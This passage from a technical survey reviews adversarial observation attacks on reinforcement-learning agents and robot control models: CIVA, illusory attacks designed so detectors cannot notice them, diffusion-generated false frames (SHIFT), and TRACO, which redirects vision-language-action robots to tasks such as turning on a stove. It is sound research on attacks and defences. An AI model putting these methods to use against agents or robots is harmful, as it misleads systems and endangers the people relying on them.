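| 32 random directions | 6.90% | 0.058 | 0.844 |
| Predicted reward instead of the critic | 4.84% | 1.054 | 0.542 |

Smoothing made the perturbation steadier but did not increase the damage. Even without smoothing, the perturbation varied less than in the all-pixel attack, because the directions were shared and each search began from the previous result. The all-pixel attack could in principle have found any perturbation that CIVA found. Its weaker result fits the dilution argument, but the attack also altered the images less by a standard measure of similarity, so it may not have used its whole budget.

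Consistency alone did not make an attack effective. A universal perturbation is constant, yet in Pong it did far less damage than MAD. Among the versions of the full attack, the one that followed the agent's prediction of its immediate reward was the most consistent and changed the actions almost as much as the full attack, but it did the least damage. Following an estimate of long-term return worked much better.

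CIVA lowers the critic's estimate for the *false* observation, the same flawed target that weakened earlier critic attacks. The critic was trained without an attack, and CIVA never computes a disturbed Q-function. The results therefore support using long-term values and consistent perturbations, but they don't test whether an attacker should account for its own later perturbations.

The comparison with PA-AD doesn't settle that question either. The study's rules allow only clean rollouts for preparation, which would leave PA-AD without the data it learns from. The appendix contradicts this by describing training on rollouts recorded under attack. But the attacker it describes outputs the whole perturbation itself, without the director and actor that make PA-AD practical for images. This attacker is much more like SA-RL, which barely beat random noise on Atari images.

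MAD's result on the walker is also doubtful. MAD is supposed to maximise the KL divergence, but it produced the smallest divergence of the six attacks, so its search probably failed.

Each average comes from five episodes, with no measure of spread. All the Pong averages are whole numbers and all the Crafter averages end in .1, which would be unlikely if the five episodes differed. The runs may have been nearly identical, in which case the small gap between CIVA and the universal perturbation on the walker means little.

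### False observations that fit together

A victim with memory can also check whether its observations make sense as a sequence. If a robot turns left and its next image shows the same wall from the same angle, something is wrong, even though each image looks normal on its own. Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022), in *Illusory Attacks*, designed attacks that would pass such a check. Let $\rho$ be the probability distribution over whole sequences of observations and actions without an attack, and $\rho_\nu$ the distribution that the victim experiences under attack $\nu$. The attacker minimises the victim's return subject to

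$$D_{KL}(\rho \,\|\, \rho_\nu) \le c$$

If $c = 0$, no statistical test on what the victim observes and does can reveal the attack.

The paper's simplest example has one step and two starting states, with probabilities 1/3 and 2/3. The victim's expected return is 1 if it observes the true state. An unconstrained attacker always shows the wrong state and reduces the return to 0, but the victim then observes the rarer state two thirds of the time, which makes the attack detectable. An undetectable attacker always shows the wrong state when the true state is the rarer one, and does so half the time when it is the common one. The victim then observes each state as often as it would without an attack, and its expected return is 1/6.

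In longer tasks, an attacker can simulate a complete false episode from a false initial state, using the real dynamics and the victim's actions. For example, a victim balancing a pole might see one that leans left and moves as a real pole would after every push, while the actual pole leans right and falls. An attacker who ignores the dynamics can't produce such a sequence.

Franzmeyer and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train attackers to stay below a chosen limit on detectability. These attackers could see the true state and everything the victim had observed and done. The researchers tested them on Hopper, HalfCheetah and two small control tasks. SA-RL did more raw damage than these illusory attacks, but a detector with a 3% false-alarm rate caught it almost every time. When detected episodes counted as no damage, the illusory attacks did the most damage. Ten human participants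 also found the illusory attacks hard to spot in videos of the two small tasks.

SA-RL plans over the whole episode for a low return, but this doesn't by itself make its false observations consistent. An attacker who wants to stay hidden has to plan for that too, and does less damage as a result. The "Illusory" attack in the CIVA study perturbs each frame separately, with a penalty for straying from a predicted image, so its results don't show how well the trained illusory attack works.

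### A wider set of images

The illusory attackers worked with short lists of numbers. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), a different group from the one that developed PA-AD, applied a similar idea to images in *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning*. Their attack, SHIFT, uses a diffusion model, which creates an image by gradually removing random noise. They trained the model on clean recordings to generate the next frame from the previous four frames and actions.

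During the attack, the gradient of $Q^\pi(s, \pi(\tilde{s}))$ steers the generated image $\tilde{s}$ towards one that makes the victim choose a low-value action in the true state $s$. A second network keeps the image realistic. The attack has no $\ell_\infty$ budget, so it can remove a pedestrian from a street or add a car.

SHIFT-O generates each frame from the true history. SHIFT-I generates it from the false frames the victim has already seen, so the frames form a continuous imaginary episode. The table shows average Freeway scores over ten runs. An undefended victim scores 34.1 without an attack.

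| Victim | Uses past frames | SHIFT-O | SHIFT-I |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN, undefended | No | 1.2 | 12.2 |
| SA-DQN | No | 19.4 | 19.4 |
| WocaR-DQN | No | 20.2 | 20.2 |
| CAR-DQN | No | 10.2 | 15.0 |
| DMBP | Yes | 22.0 | 19.2 |
| DP-DQN | Yes | 21.8 | 10.6 |

SHIFT-I did more damage than SHIFT-O only against the two defences that use past frames to reconstruct the true image. In this game, a consistent false history helped the attacker only when the victim had past frames to compare with the current one.

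SHIFT is a value-weighted attack because it uses the victim's clean Q-function, and its advantage over older attacks doesn't come from planning. Against DP-DQN, a per-frame PGD attack and PA-AD both left a score of 29.0 with a budget of 15 brightness levels. PA-AD's planning didn't help there, presumably because the defence removed most of what either attack added. Rotating the image by one degree left a score of 27.2 without using values or dynamics, so SHIFT's wider choice of images explains at least part of its success.

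Value guidance probably explains another part of the difference. SHIFT-O did more damage than the rotation, even though it changed the victim's action in fewer steps (22.8% versus 26.9%).

For SHIFT-I, the guidance may matter less than the imaginary episode. When Sun, Liu and colleagues applied the value guidance at no more than a quarter of the steps, the victim still saw false frames throughout, and DP-DQN scored 7.4, lower than the 10.6 under full guidance. A victim that sees an imaginary road can't avoid the real cars, whatever Q-function the attacker uses. They didn't test a version with no guidance, which would show how much of the damage comes from the false frames alone.

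In Pong, DMBP, which uses past frames, was a strong defence against small perturbations. PGD with a budget of one brightness level reduced an undefended PPO victim's score to −21, but the same victim scored 20.8 with DMBP. SHIFT-I reduced the defended victim's score to −20.0.

### Robots that follow written instructions

Vision-language-action models, such as OpenVLA, control robots from camera images and written instructions. *Enhancing Visual Task-Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models via Closed-Loop Optimization* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares attacks on these models that use clean states with attacks that use disturbed states. The attacker wants the robot to do a different task from the one the user requested, such as turning on a stove instead of moving an object. A single perturbation has to work for every frame.

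The usual method records the model performing the attacker's task and looks for a perturbation that reproduces those actions on the recorded images. Once the robot drifts away from the recorded path, however, the recorded actions may no longer be the right ones. The new method, TRACO, repeats this cycle:

1. Run the robot with the current perturbation and the user's instruction, and record the states it reaches.
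2. Give the same model the clean images of those states with the attacker's instruction, and record the actions it chooses.
3. Adjust the perturbation so that the robot chooses those actions under the user's instruction.

TRACO also concentrates on the point where progress stalls. It compares the position of the robot's hand with a successful recording, finds how far into the recording the two stay within 4 centimetres of each other, and trains on the state at that point and the states before it.

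With a budget of 8 brightness levels, TRACO raised the average success rate across five models from 46.9% to 85.2%. In room layouts the attacker hadn't used, it rose from 43.2% to 75.9%. For visible patches the gain was smaller, from 46.6% to 53.5%, and for one model the success rate fell.

An experiment on one of the models separates the two changes:

| States used to compute the perturbation | Success |
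|---|---|
| Fixed clean recordings | 43.6% |
| Disturbed states from all rounds so far | 36.4% |
| Disturbed states from the current round | 58.4% |
| Current round, concentrated where progress stalls | 89.2% |

Training on the states that the victim visits under the current perturbation added 15 percentage points. Pooling these with states from earlier rounds did worse than never updating the recordings. This agrees with the exact gradient, which requires states from the current perturbation. Choosing which of those states to train on added more, 31 points.

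TRACO has no reward or value function. Like the attack on written instructions by Puthumanaillam and colleagues, it compares actions directly, so its results support using disturbed states but don't test the disturbed Q-function. It took about 89 minutes per task to prepare, compared with 396 for the usual method, even though it needed about 50 runs of the robot in simulation.

Ye and colleagues also tried printed patches on a real robot arm. TRACO made the arm pick up the wrong object in 8 of 15 trials, compared with 4 of 15 for the usual method, a difference that could easily be due to chance.
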